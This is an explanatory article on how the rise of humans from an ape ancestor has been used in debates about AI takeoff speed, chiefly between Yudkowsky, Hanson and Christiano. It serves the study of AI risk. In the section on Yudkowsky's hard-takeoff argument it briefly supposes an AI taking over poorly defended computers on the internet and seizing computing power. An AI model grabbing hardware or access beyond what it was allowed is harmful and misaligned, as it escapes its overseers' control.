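# The argument from human evolution in debates about AI takeoff, 2008–2026

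## What does the comparison between apes and humans claim about AI?

The argument from human evolution concerns how suddenly artificial intelligence (AI) might overtake human beings. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Since then, humans have built cities and put people on the moon, while chimpanzees still forage for fruit. Some people who study the future of AI take this as a sign that a small improvement in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, and that AI could therefore surpass people with little warning.

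The argument became prominent in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and Robin Hanson, an economist, debated the future of AI on their shared blog. Hanson thought the same history supported a different forecast from Yudkowsky's. Later critics, especially the AI researcher Paul Christiano, accepted that the jump from apes to humans happened but denied that it implies much about machines.

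### Three questions about takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. One common reason for expecting such a period is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Scott Alexander's blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) illustrates this with Codex, an OpenAI tool that writes computer code. Codex might speed programmers up slightly, and so do 1% of the work of making the next AI. A better system might do 5%, or 50%. A system that could do anything a person can do would do all of it, working faster than people and in millions of copies.

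People who argue about takeoff often merge three questions, one of which is how long it lasts. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasting, says a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated the gap between them in "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

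Another question is how sudden takeoff would be, and the usual names for the possibilities are misleading. A fast takeoff (also "hard takeoff", or "foom", the word from the 2008 debate) happens so quickly that weaker AI has not already transformed the world. In a gradual takeoff (also "slow", "soft" or "continuous"), slightly weaker systems come first, and their effects are already very large, only slightly smaller than those of the systems that follow. The 2021 post *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, which introduces an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano, describes general AI arriving after several years of wild economic growth in the gradual case and as a phase change in the fast one.

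Christiano (2018) defended the gradual picture in *Takeoff speeds* by arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the slightly worse AI first. He also proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which Christiano expects to come before the 100% growth needed to double in one year.

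A takeoff can be gradual in this sense and still be short. Davidson, in his summary *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, assumes no discontinuities and still gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and about a 60% chance that it lasts less than five. Alexander compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous and very steep. Defenders of fast takeoff need only a steep enough stretch of the curve, not a literal break in it.

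The remaining question is whether one project gets most of the advantage, which is called a local takeoff, or the whole economy speeds up together. This question is also independent of the others, since one firm could pull ahead over ten years and a whole economy could, in principle, double in months.

The human case is mainly evidence about how sudden an AI takeoff might be. It also bears on who would gain from one, because a single species took nearly all the gains. It is a poor guide to how many years a takeoff would last, for reasons given below.

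### The biology

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor and have been evolving separately for the same length of time, though debaters often say as shorthand that humans evolved from chimpanzees. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie et al., 2025) presents nearly complete genomes for six ape species and dates the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, or roughly a quarter of a million generations at 25 years each.

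Percentages of shared DNA depend on what one counts, and they do not measure how different two brains are. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the two species share 95% of their genome, and popular accounts often give 98% or 99%. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either fails to line up with another ape's or does not match it one-to-one, partly because repetitive stretches of DNA change quickly and partly because they are hard to align. Yet the new ape genomes contain counterparts for at least 99% of human genes. The team also identified several human-only genes that researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

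An adult human brain averages about 1,350 cubic centimetres and an adult chimpanzee's a little under 400. The human brain is about three and a half times as large, which debaters sometimes round to three and sometimes to four. Davidson counts synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and also gets a ratio of about three.

Most of the achievements people have in mind when they call humans more capable than apes are much more recent than the human brain. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing a little over 5,000 years ago and steam-powered industry about 250 years ago. Farming has therefore existed for about the last 0.2% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and industry for about the last 0.004%.

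### The inference, step by step

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) opens *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with the argument in two sentences. Humans became much more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, very quickly compared with earlier progress. This supports the idea that AIs will at some point also start to improve very quickly. Written out in full, the reasoning has four steps:

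1. The brains of humans and chimpanzees differ only a little in design.
2. That little difference produced a very large difference in ability.
3. The possible designs for AI may therefore contain similar steps, where a small change brings a large gain.
4. AI developers may cross one of these steps suddenly.

The evidence that humans and chimpanzees differ little in design is the short time since their lineages split and the large overlap in their genes. This assumes that time or DNA is a fair measure of design. Yudkowsky (2008) mocks a related assumption in *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two imaginary observers of early hominins (members of the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees). The sceptical observer reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominins and so must be 95% as good at trading ideas, which is false. A 5% difference in DNA need not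 mean a 5% difference in brain design either, because a few changes to genes that control growth could reorganise much of the brain.

The step from design to ability assumes that differences in the brain explain why humans have more control over their surroundings than any other ape. But people 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as people have now, and they did not farm. Measured by technology, most of the gap in ability between humans and other apes appeared much later, and it may be due to the knowledge people accumulated rather than the brains they were born with.

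Applying the comparison to AI requires assuming that the large gain from apes to humans reflects something about minds in general, rather than something about apes or the way natural selection works. It also requires assuming that AI developers are searching among designs that resemble brains in the relevant way. Moreover, the comparison rests on a single case. Only members of a lineage that made such a gain could ask about it, so the fact that it happened in ours is weak evidence about how easily it happens.

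The final step assumes that developers will reach the large gain before they have collected many smaller ones. It also requires AI research to make comparable progress much faster than evolution did, a premise people tend to leave out. The rise of humans looks sudden on a chart of the last 500 million years, but it took a few million years, far longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. A change that is sudden for evolution could therefore be slow for a government or a company. It is plausible that AI research is much faster, since engineers do not wait for generations to breed, but the comparison between apes and humans does not establish this.

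The comparison supports the possibility of a sudden takeoff better than it supports any particular probability. When a reader of *Surprised by Brains* asked how the comparison was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was a surface analogy. He wrote that its main purpose was to counter the habit of dismissing a prospect because it sounds absurd.

### Seven separate claims

Over the years the debaters have attached several different propositions to the comparison. A person can accept or reject each of them singly.

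- The small-change claim is that a small biological change to an ape brain produced a very large gain in ability. It combines the first two steps above.
- The steady-returns claim is that natural selection kept improving hominin intelligence without each step becoming much harder. Yudkowsky developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper about returns on cognitive reinvestment: how much extra intelligence a mind gains by spending its present intelligence on improving itself.
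- The algorithms-over-size claim is that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee minds comes from better brain organisation, and only a smaller part from more brain.
- The one-lineage claim is that a single lineage took nearly all the gains and its close relatives could not share them. Those who expect a local takeoff have the most use for it.
- The accumulation claim is that the human advantage comes mainly from passing on and building up knowledge. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope relied on it in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), whose title refers to a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains.
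- The different-target claim is that evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so a sudden gain in them is little guide to technologies that people build on purpose. This is Christiano's main reply.
- The growth-mode claim is that the arrival of humans was one of several moments at which growth moved to a faster rate. It is Hanson's, and he thinks such moments are few: in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) he wrote that changes in the growth rate "have actually been very rare".

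Some of these claims are more compatible than the tone of the debate suggests. The small-change and accumulation claims can both be true if a modest change to the brain let apes start building up knowledge. Christiano does not deny the small-change claim, and he uses it in his reply. The algorithms-over-size claim matters mostly for deciding what to watch in AI. If extra brain size explains most of the human advantage, observers can watch the growth of models and computing budgets, which outsiders can roughly track, but if the brain's organisation explains it, the decisive step could be an idea that nobody anticipates.

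### One fact, two conclusions

If a simple change to a chimpanzee-like ancestor would have made it much better at accumulating culture, then small changes can have huge effects, and Yudkowsky's side concludes that AI researchers may stumble on one. Christiano draws the opposite forecast from the same premise. He argues that if the change was simple and evolution still took so long to make it, then evolution was not selecting for that ability. AI developers are always trying to make their systems more useful, so he expects them to find the simple improvements early and progress to be smoother than it was for apes.

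Even if the supposition is false, Christiano is not necessarily right. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out that if no simple change would have done it, then human ancestors must have crossed a fairly sharp threshold on the way from chimpanzee-like creatures, and we should expect a similar one as AI developers train larger networks on more data. Choosing between the forecasts therefore requires a view about how evolution searches and how engineers search, which the history of apes alone does not provide.

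### Chronology of the exchanges

The people arguing for gradual takeoff have changed. Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. In 2022 Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano had taken over the gradualist side. Yudkowsky has argued the other side throughout, most recently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares.

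| Year | Exchange |
| --- | --- |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky and Hanson debate on their blog; Yudkowsky publishes *Surprised by Brains* |
| 2011 | Yudkowsky and Hanson debate again, in person |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky recasts the argument in terms of returns in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* |
| 2018 | Christiano publishes *Takeoff speeds* on 24 February, with the different-target claim |
| 2020 | Ngo examines Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* |
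| 2021 | Yudkowsky and Christiano argue directly, on a Discord server, from 14 September |
| 2023 | Davidson publishes his compute-based report; Pope rejects evolution as evidence for a sudden leap |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares bring human evolution to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

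## What did Yudkowsky infer from the rise of humans in 2008?

Yudkowsky made most of his case in half a dozen blog posts between 23 November and 5 December 2008. He predicted that an AI would at some point improve so much within weeks, or even hours, that it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Only one of the posts is mainly about the rise of humans. In the others, he uses human evolution as an example, a source of rough numbers and sometimes a contrast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange, including some of their comments on each other's posts.

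### The Believer and the Skeptic

The two speakers in *Surprised by Brains* have watched the universe up to the first hominins with language, but they have never seen intelligence at work. The Believer thinks that brains will soon design complicated machines far faster than natural selection can. The Skeptic answers that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a handaxe hardly compares with a dividing cell. The Skeptic suggests that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, while the Believer was thinking of a thousand times faster.

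Many of the Skeptic's objections resemble ones people make about AI. The Skeptic asks how brains could build anything when they have no ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. The Believer can only say that brains will think of a way, and the Skeptic complains that this treats brains as magic fairy dust. The Skeptic also expects diminishing returns to better brains. The Believer replies that brains have kept getting larger, an early form of the steady-returns claim.

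Yudkowsky makes even the Believer's predictions too cautious. Trying to say something outrageous, the Believer predicts that in a billion years brains will design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Carmakers now design more complex machines than that every few years. The Believer also guesses that as little as a million years might pass between the first accurate way of storing information, presumably writing, and machines as complicated as cells. People began writing about 5,000 years ago, which is 0.5% of that time.

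### Why chimpanzees did not keep up

The Skeptic then asks why only hominins would take off, since Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that they should gain by trading with chimpanzees. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing every good. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could give in return would be worth.

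The Skeptic claims that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas. The claim starts from the reasonable premise that most of the selection that shaped hominin brains also shaped chimpanzee brains, since the two lineages split only a few million years ago.

The Believer replies that there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity". A slightly more complex brain might be so much more capable that chimpanzees could not keep up, despite the recent split. This is the first statement of the small-change claim in the debate, and the chimpanzees' exclusion from the exchange of ideas is the first statement of the one-lineage claim. When the Skeptic asks why returns would behave like this, the Believer offers several possible mechanisms, which fared differently in Yudkowsky's later posts:

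- Learning may compound during childhood, so that a slightly better learner becomes a far more capable adult. Yudkowsky did not take this up again in his posts on cascades, recursion and hard takeoff.
- Slightly better abstraction may let a mind find solutions much faster. He developed this into an account of insight, but used it mainly to contrast people with natural selection, and not with chimpanzees.
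- A brain may become powerful enough to control itself. In December he named this as an obvious candidate for the decisive change.
- Thinking may have a critical threshold, so that one missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying. He kept the threshold but conceded that the gear could not be literal, because evolution cannot have built a working machine around a part that was not there yet.
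- Hominins may have started down a steep slope in the fitness landscape, where a series of genetic changes each paid off, while chimpanzees never reached the start of it. He defended this the very next day.

The Believer adds that all of these may be true and may multiply each other's effects. Yudkowsky therefore had many possible explanations but no evidence that singled one out.

The explanation for the rise of humans affects what to expect from AI. In December, Yudkowsky considered another possible explanation, that hominins became more curious and applied the brains they already had to new problems. He would not expect this cause to produce a sudden jump in AI, but he would expect AI to be more effective at an early stage than the history of apes suggests, because a developer can point a system at useful problems from the start. This concession is close to Christiano's claim ten years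 later that evolution and AI developers select for different things.

### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

On 24 November, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky began to list the processes that could make progress sudden. One was the cascade, a series of improvements in which each makes the next more likely. He guessed that hominins first became better at modelling one another, which helped them model themselves. Modelling themselves supported recursive thought, which made language possible. Language led to politics, in which outwitting others was an advantage, and eventually hominins began to prefer witty mates. He ended this sequence with "or something", because fossils do not show what happened in what order.

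His other example is farming. Farmers stayed in one place and traded repeatedly, so they needed records of debts, and these records led to writing. Farming also produced the surpluses and cities that let some people specialise. In both examples the background process could stay the same while the results sped up. Yudkowsky wrote that "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs", meaning that natural selection did not have to work any faster on hominins than on other animals.

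*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to many design improvements rather than a single lucky mutation, so the change was small only by comparison with everything evolution had done before. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a cascade looks like a jump mainly from a distance, since observers close to one could see each step. Cascades therefore explain how a lineage can leave its relatives far behind, but they give less reason to think that an AI takeoff would come without warning. Yudkowsky added that cascades are very hard to predict, and that he was generalising from one case produced by a process very unlike human thought.

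A cycle is a repeatable process whose output feeds back into its input. Yudkowsky's example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The number *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite until the 57th layer made a self-sustaining reaction possible. With *k* at just 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, whereas at 0.9994 it would have died away.

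Yudkowsky wanted readers to ask a similar question about AI: how many further improvements does each improvement set off? He gave no hominin example of a cycle, and he had no value of *k* for AI, whereas Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer would make the pile's reaction self-sustaining. A commenter on the post noted that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that would let anyone quantify his prediction.

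Insight is abstract knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Natural selection mostly tests small variations on existing genes. The closest thing to an insight that Yudkowsky found in evolution was the ribosome, which can make far more kinds of protein than it made when it first evolved. People can understand why a design works and skip many intermediate steps, so there is reason to expect AI research to move faster than evolution did.

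Recursion, which he took up on 25 November, is the most important of these ideas for his forecast. It happens when a mind improves itself in ways that make it better at improving itself further. Not every program that works on itself does this. Yudkowsky imagined an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own code. If it speeds itself up by 20%, it might use the extra time to reach 24%, then 24.8%, but it would never get beyond 25%. He also discussed EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could change its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used for changing rules, but it too eventually stopped improving.

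In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December, Yudkowsky explained the idea with the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. Over a century the friend collects $50,000 in interest, but would have gained about $1.3 million by reinvesting it at the same rate.

Yudkowsky compared AI with human evolution, but the process he most feared in AI, a mind redesigning itself, did not occur in hominins. Natural selection improved their brains, and people later invented farming and science using brains that had changed very little.

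### From natural selection to hard takeoff

Combining these points on 1 and 2 December, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection, working in much the same way throughout, had improved hominin brains at a steady or slightly rising rate. For instance, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the earlier step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Brains then stayed roughly constant while human knowledge and technology grew exponentially or faster. He inferred that an AI that could rewrite its own thinking would join the two processes, because its discoveries would improve its ability to make more.

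In the simplest mathematical version, *y* stands for a mind's ability. If something outside the mind improves its ability at a constant rate *m*, then d*y*/d*t* = *m*, and ability grows linearly. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to the mind's own ability, then d*y*/d*t* = *my*, and ability grows exponentially, as e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky used the second equation to show why trends from a past without this feedback loop might not continue once the loop exists. He did not think that a real AI would follow that equation.

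Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or improve explosively. For it to improve at a pace people could comfortably follow, returns on self-improvement would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. He expected human programmers to drive the AI's progress for a long time before takeoff, which would begin when the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

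The equation does not establish this, because exponential growth can be as slow as that of today's world economy, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate of *m*. One reader objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions should not rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has to know an asteroid's exact path to say that it will probably miss one small region of space. This reply is fair if nothing pushes AI progress towards a human pace. But, as the same reader pointed out, people do the early work of improving an AI, and the AI continues to depend on a human economy for its parts. This is a reason to expect progress at something like human speed for a while, perhaps for long enough to matter.

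The gap between humans and chimpanzees played a smaller part in Yudkowsky's argument than its later fame suggests. He wrote that it "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, and he gave considerations on both sides. Human and chimpanzee brains look similar in gross anatomy, which suggests that evolution did not greatly redesign the brain. But a few million years is enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the gap could be the combined result of a cascade of changes. He allowed that perhaps none of this applied to AIs, because programmers, not evolution, build them.

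He also cited the sudden increase in the sophistication of tools and other artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago. This is weak evidence for a final change to the brain, because accumulated knowledge explains the timing at least as well. The increase also looks less sudden than it once did, since archaeologists have found engraved ochre and shell beads more than 70,000 years old in southern Africa.

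Yudkowsky also compared how fast brains and AI hardware could grow. He wrote that hominin brains had grown fivefold in about five million years, although three- or fourfold is closer. A successful AI, he suggested, might expand onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes, for example by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. This contrast holds whether or not there was a threshold between chimpanzees and humans. But it doesn't show how much the AI would gain from the extra hardware, and Yudkowsky thought that better software explained much more of the human advantage than bigger brains did.

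### Why he expected one project to win

In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson noted that useful genes can hardly cross between species, whereas people have always copied each other's inventions, and asked what would stop improvements in AI from spreading the same way. Yudkowsky answered that takeoff would run mostly on "brainware", meaning changes to the mind's design. Although people can adopt each other's tools, they can't install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons in a human head. Doing so would take technology so advanced that an AI could build a much better brain from scratch with the same resources.

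Yudkowsky's argument explains how humans could end up in the position of the chimpanzees, but not why one AI would leave the others behind. Hanson pressed him on this second point. Two AIs built in similar ways might share a better algorithm more easily than two people share a skill, since software can be copied perfectly. The hominin case also gives little support for a single AI pulling ahead, because the benefits went to a whole population whose members learned from one another, and only other species were excluded.

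Yudkowsky had further reasons, some of which he had given a week earlier in comments reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argued that the more competitors differ in design, the more their performance varies. He also argued that projects with different values are less likely than fellow scientists to share what they find, and that an AI that seizes computing power can defend it against other AIs. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve further. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Douglas Engelbart did not. Engelbart was the computer pioneer whose team invented the mouse in the 1960s while building tools to help it build better tools.

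Most of these reasons work only if takeoff is fast. A rival six months behind has no time to respond to a takeoff that lasts two weeks. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival can hire away staff, copy published ideas or steal the software. The one-lineage claim is therefore weak independent evidence for a local takeoff. Chimpanzees had millions of years to catch up and could not, but they were cut off from human innovations in a way that a rival AI company would not be.

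### Possibility and probability

Yudkowsky offered the analogy mainly to counter absurdity bias. He also said in the comments that the arrival of AI would not be like that of human intelligence, and that he was choosing his analogies using knowledge they did not contain. If so, the case for a fast takeoff must depend on that other knowledge, which in 2008 was mostly his argument about recursion.

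One commenter called the dialogue "a brilliant parable on behalf of possibility" but complained that it had no bearing on probability. The complaint is nearly right. Anyone who gives a sudden takeoff practically no chance just because nothing like it has happened before is using the Skeptic's rule. That rule failed when humans appeared, so they should raise their estimate. Someone who already gives a sudden takeoff a 10% chance learns very little from the dialogue.

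The Believer also has the advantage of speaking at the right moment. Another commenter noted that the timing of the takeover would have been much harder to predict from a random time before human brains existed. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and a Believer who saw the first ones and expected them to transform the planet shortly would have been wrong for nearly all of that time. In 2008 nobody could tell whether AI was at a stage comparable to the first brains or to the first language.

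The dialogue refutes the Skeptic's inference about chimpanzees by showing that two minds can share most of their design and still differ enormously in what they can do, but it is harder to say how often this happens. Gorillas split from the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees only a few million years before those two split from each other, and chimpanzees are not much more capable than gorillas. Among the living great apes, species with similar brains usually have similar abilities, and humans are the one exception.

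## Why did Hanson see the same history as a change in growth rates?

Hanson also thought that the rise of humans was a rare turning point and expected machine intelligence to transform the world very quickly. But he listed the rise of humans alongside the beginnings of farming and industry and asked how much each had sped up growth, rather than treating the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a clue to how minds work.

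### Four growth modes

In 2008 Hanson described history as long periods of steady growth, which he called growth modes, separated by a few sudden changes to a faster rate. Within a mode, whatever is growing doubles at regular intervals, and each new mode has a much shorter interval than the last. In his summary, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, the faster modes began with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

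The doubling times come from Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which fitted curves to estimates of world product (the total value of what people produce) over the last two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates rely on population and on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. For the time before humans, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brain instead.

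| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | 600 million | 34 million years | – |
| Humans (hunting) | 2 million | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 200 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Hanson then supposed that the next change would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the three speed-ups gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

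By 2008 Hanson was giving a wider range, from a week to a month. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum that June, he started from the 15 years that world output then took to double and assumed a speed-up of 60 to 250 times. But those numbers give a range of about three weeks to three months. A week to a month fits better with a starting point of 6.3 years, the doubling time that his paper expected the industrial economy to reach eventually.

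Hanson was less precise about when the change would come. Output had doubled about nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era. If every era lasts a similar number of doublings, the next era is already overdue. But brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and an industrial era of 16 doublings would end around 2075.

### Three speed-ups

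Hanson's series for world product has 54 data points, but his forecast depends on three speed-ups. The one for humans is the most doubtful, because it compares the growth of brains with the growth of a population, which Hanson acknowledged are not directly comparable. If he had used the body mass of the largest animal, which doubled about every 70 million years, the speed-up would have been a factor of about 310. No measure of output covers both the animals that lived before humans and the human economy, so his figures cannot really establish that the rise of humans was about as large a change as farming or industry.

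The growth rate for the hunting era is also uncertain. Hanson had only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Steady growth fits these numbers, but so do many less regular histories.

The forecast also depends on which curve one fits. Hanson tried adding four exponential curves together, which gave an average error of 1.8%, but this sum needed an extra mode, starting around 1730 and doubling every 58 years, that he found hard to interpret. He preferred a formula with three curves and an adjustable speed of transition between them, which had an average error of 1.7%. The two formulas fit the past almost equally well, but the one he preferred implies that the economy will soon double every few weeks, while extrapolating from the simple sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four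 years.

Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts for the next century with what happened. World product grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, but his preferred formula predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition to industry too late.

More recent growth also fits the preferred formula poorly. With the full data, the formula had the industrial mode overtaking the older one in 2020, when the economy should grow at the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. If that is the industrial mode's true doubling time, industry sped up growth by a factor of only 40, and the same method gives a next doubling time of between one and seven months. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but the apparent regularity of the speed-ups,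 Hanson's main reason for extrapolating them, would largely disappear.

Hanson made his claim tentatively. He put the probability that the series would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. In the abstract of Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Later researchers have doubted that anyone can do much better with these data. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, someone who had modeled long-run growth mathematically wrote that the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might be no more enlightening than verbal debate.

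### A fast change shared by an economy

Hanson forecast a very fast change, although people often describe him as the gradualist in the 2008 debate. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold. It is unclear whether this would count as a slow takeoff on the test Christiano later proposed, because output would have to double over four years, most of which would fall within this short transition.

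Hanson differed from Yudkowsky mainly about what would drive the growth. He thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century was to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands or less. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human workers would affect almost every industry. By comparison, even a huge improvement in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the American economy.

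Growth would accelerate partly because a factory can make a machine worker much faster than people can raise and educate a child. Machine workers would also keep getting cheaper, because the cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, and a larger economy would spend more on improving computers. None of this requires a machine to be more intelligent than a person or able to redesign itself. On this view, growth could speed up a hundred-fold without any equivalent of the step from chimpanzees to humans.

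Hanson thought most people would share in the growth as owners rather than as workers, whereas chimpanzees had no comparable claim on the human economy. Wages might fall too low to live on while the value of land and businesses rose about as fast as the economy. A small part of this wealth would be enough for people to live comfortably, although someone who owned nothing would need help from others.

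Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky would put the chance above 10%. Much of this difference came from their views about innovation. Hanson believed that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them, so one team with a few brilliant ideas would not get far.

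Hanson's main example was Engelbart's team of toolmakers, which demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Its work was close to an ideal test of whether a small group could get ahead of others by improving its own tools. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. This is good evidence that self-improvement can depend on outsiders and stall. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could do all the work itself, because Engelbart's tools still needed people to use them.

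### Why the first farmers did not keep their lead

Hanson accepted that early humans, unlike Engelbart's team, had kept nearly all the gains from their innovation. In his June 2008 blog post *History of Transition Inequality*, he noted that human ancestors had passed through bottlenecks, and that everyone alive today descends from at most a few thousand individuals at those times. Later waves of people leaving Africa seem to have almost completely displaced earlier ones. Multicellular life was similarly unequal, since a lineage that was probably tiny at first soon came to dominate.

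The first farmers and industrialists gained much less relative to everyone else. Hanson explained why in the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, where he answered the one-lineage claim by arguing that inventions leak from person to person, whereas useful genes seldom leave a species. He had already made the argument more generally in a post on 16 November 2008. In his account, competitors stay closer together when information leaks, when they use shared standards that make leaks easier to exploit, and when they buy from each other, so a winner's suppliers also gain. They drift apart when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when winning once provides the resources to win again.

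The question for AI is whether an improvement would spread like a farming technique or stay within one system, as a gene stays within a species. Yudkowsky, who expected the decisive improvements to be changes in the design of minds, was shocked that Hanson treated Engelbart's mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex. He pointed out that people could now deliberately move genes between humans and chimpanzees, but only because humans had first gained an enormous technological advantage. Hanson still wanted a reason why one AI's discoveries would not reach the others, and asked why an AI with bad intentions would go to war when it could trade.

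Hanson's history contains cases of both kinds, but it doesn't show which kind AI resembles. AI companies hire each other's staff and buy similar chips, as his argument would suggest. But a company can hide a program on its own servers more easily than a farmer can hide a crop.

Hanson's growth forecast also makes the speed of leaks more important. If a leading project doubled its output every month while its rivals stood still, it would be 64 times as large by the time a rival copied it six months later. With a doubling time of two weeks, the factor would be about 8,000. His argument therefore holds only if copying speeds up along with everything else, or if the leader depends so heavily on suppliers that it cannot grow much faster than the economy around it. Both conditions are plausible in an economy of many machine workers, but less so if a single AI can do most of its suppliers' work.

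### Tested abstractions or underlying causes?

The dispute about leaks was partly about method. Forecasters often distinguish the outside view, which starts from how similar cases (the "reference class") turned out, from the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand. Hanson preferred to talk about abstractions, which ignore some details to bring out others. For example, one can describe a hammer by its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it strikes, or by its texture and colour to judge whether it would look good on a wall, and neither description is deeper than the other.

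Hanson argued that economists had spent decades testing abstractions about innovation and growth on familiar cases. He thought these abstractions should apply to a self-improving AI because its capacity would also grow as its knowledge accumulated. Yudkowsky was asking people to rely on concepts he had largely worked out himself, such as "optimization power", roughly the ability to find rare good designs among an enormous number of bad ones. Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that these concepts worked.

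Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's conclusion depended mostly on his choice of cases. He wrote that to put human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He had not even thought of farming as a major innovation, because it changed how many people there were but not how they thought. His own closest comparison for self-improving AI was the origin of life. Someone who started from that case would expect a far more drastic change than someone who started from farming, and the outside view provides no rule for choosing the starting case.

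He also distrusted extending a trend past a change in its cause. Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, depends on engineers who think at human speed. If minds running a million times faster replaced them, he would expect progress to speed up. For the same reason, he objected to forecasting a one-month doubling time without asking what the next innovation would be. He guessed that drugs that each added five IQ points might cut the doubling time to about seven years. A self-improving AI, on the other hand, could grow much faster than Hanson's forecast allowed. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional and covered the next big innovation, whatever it turned out to be.

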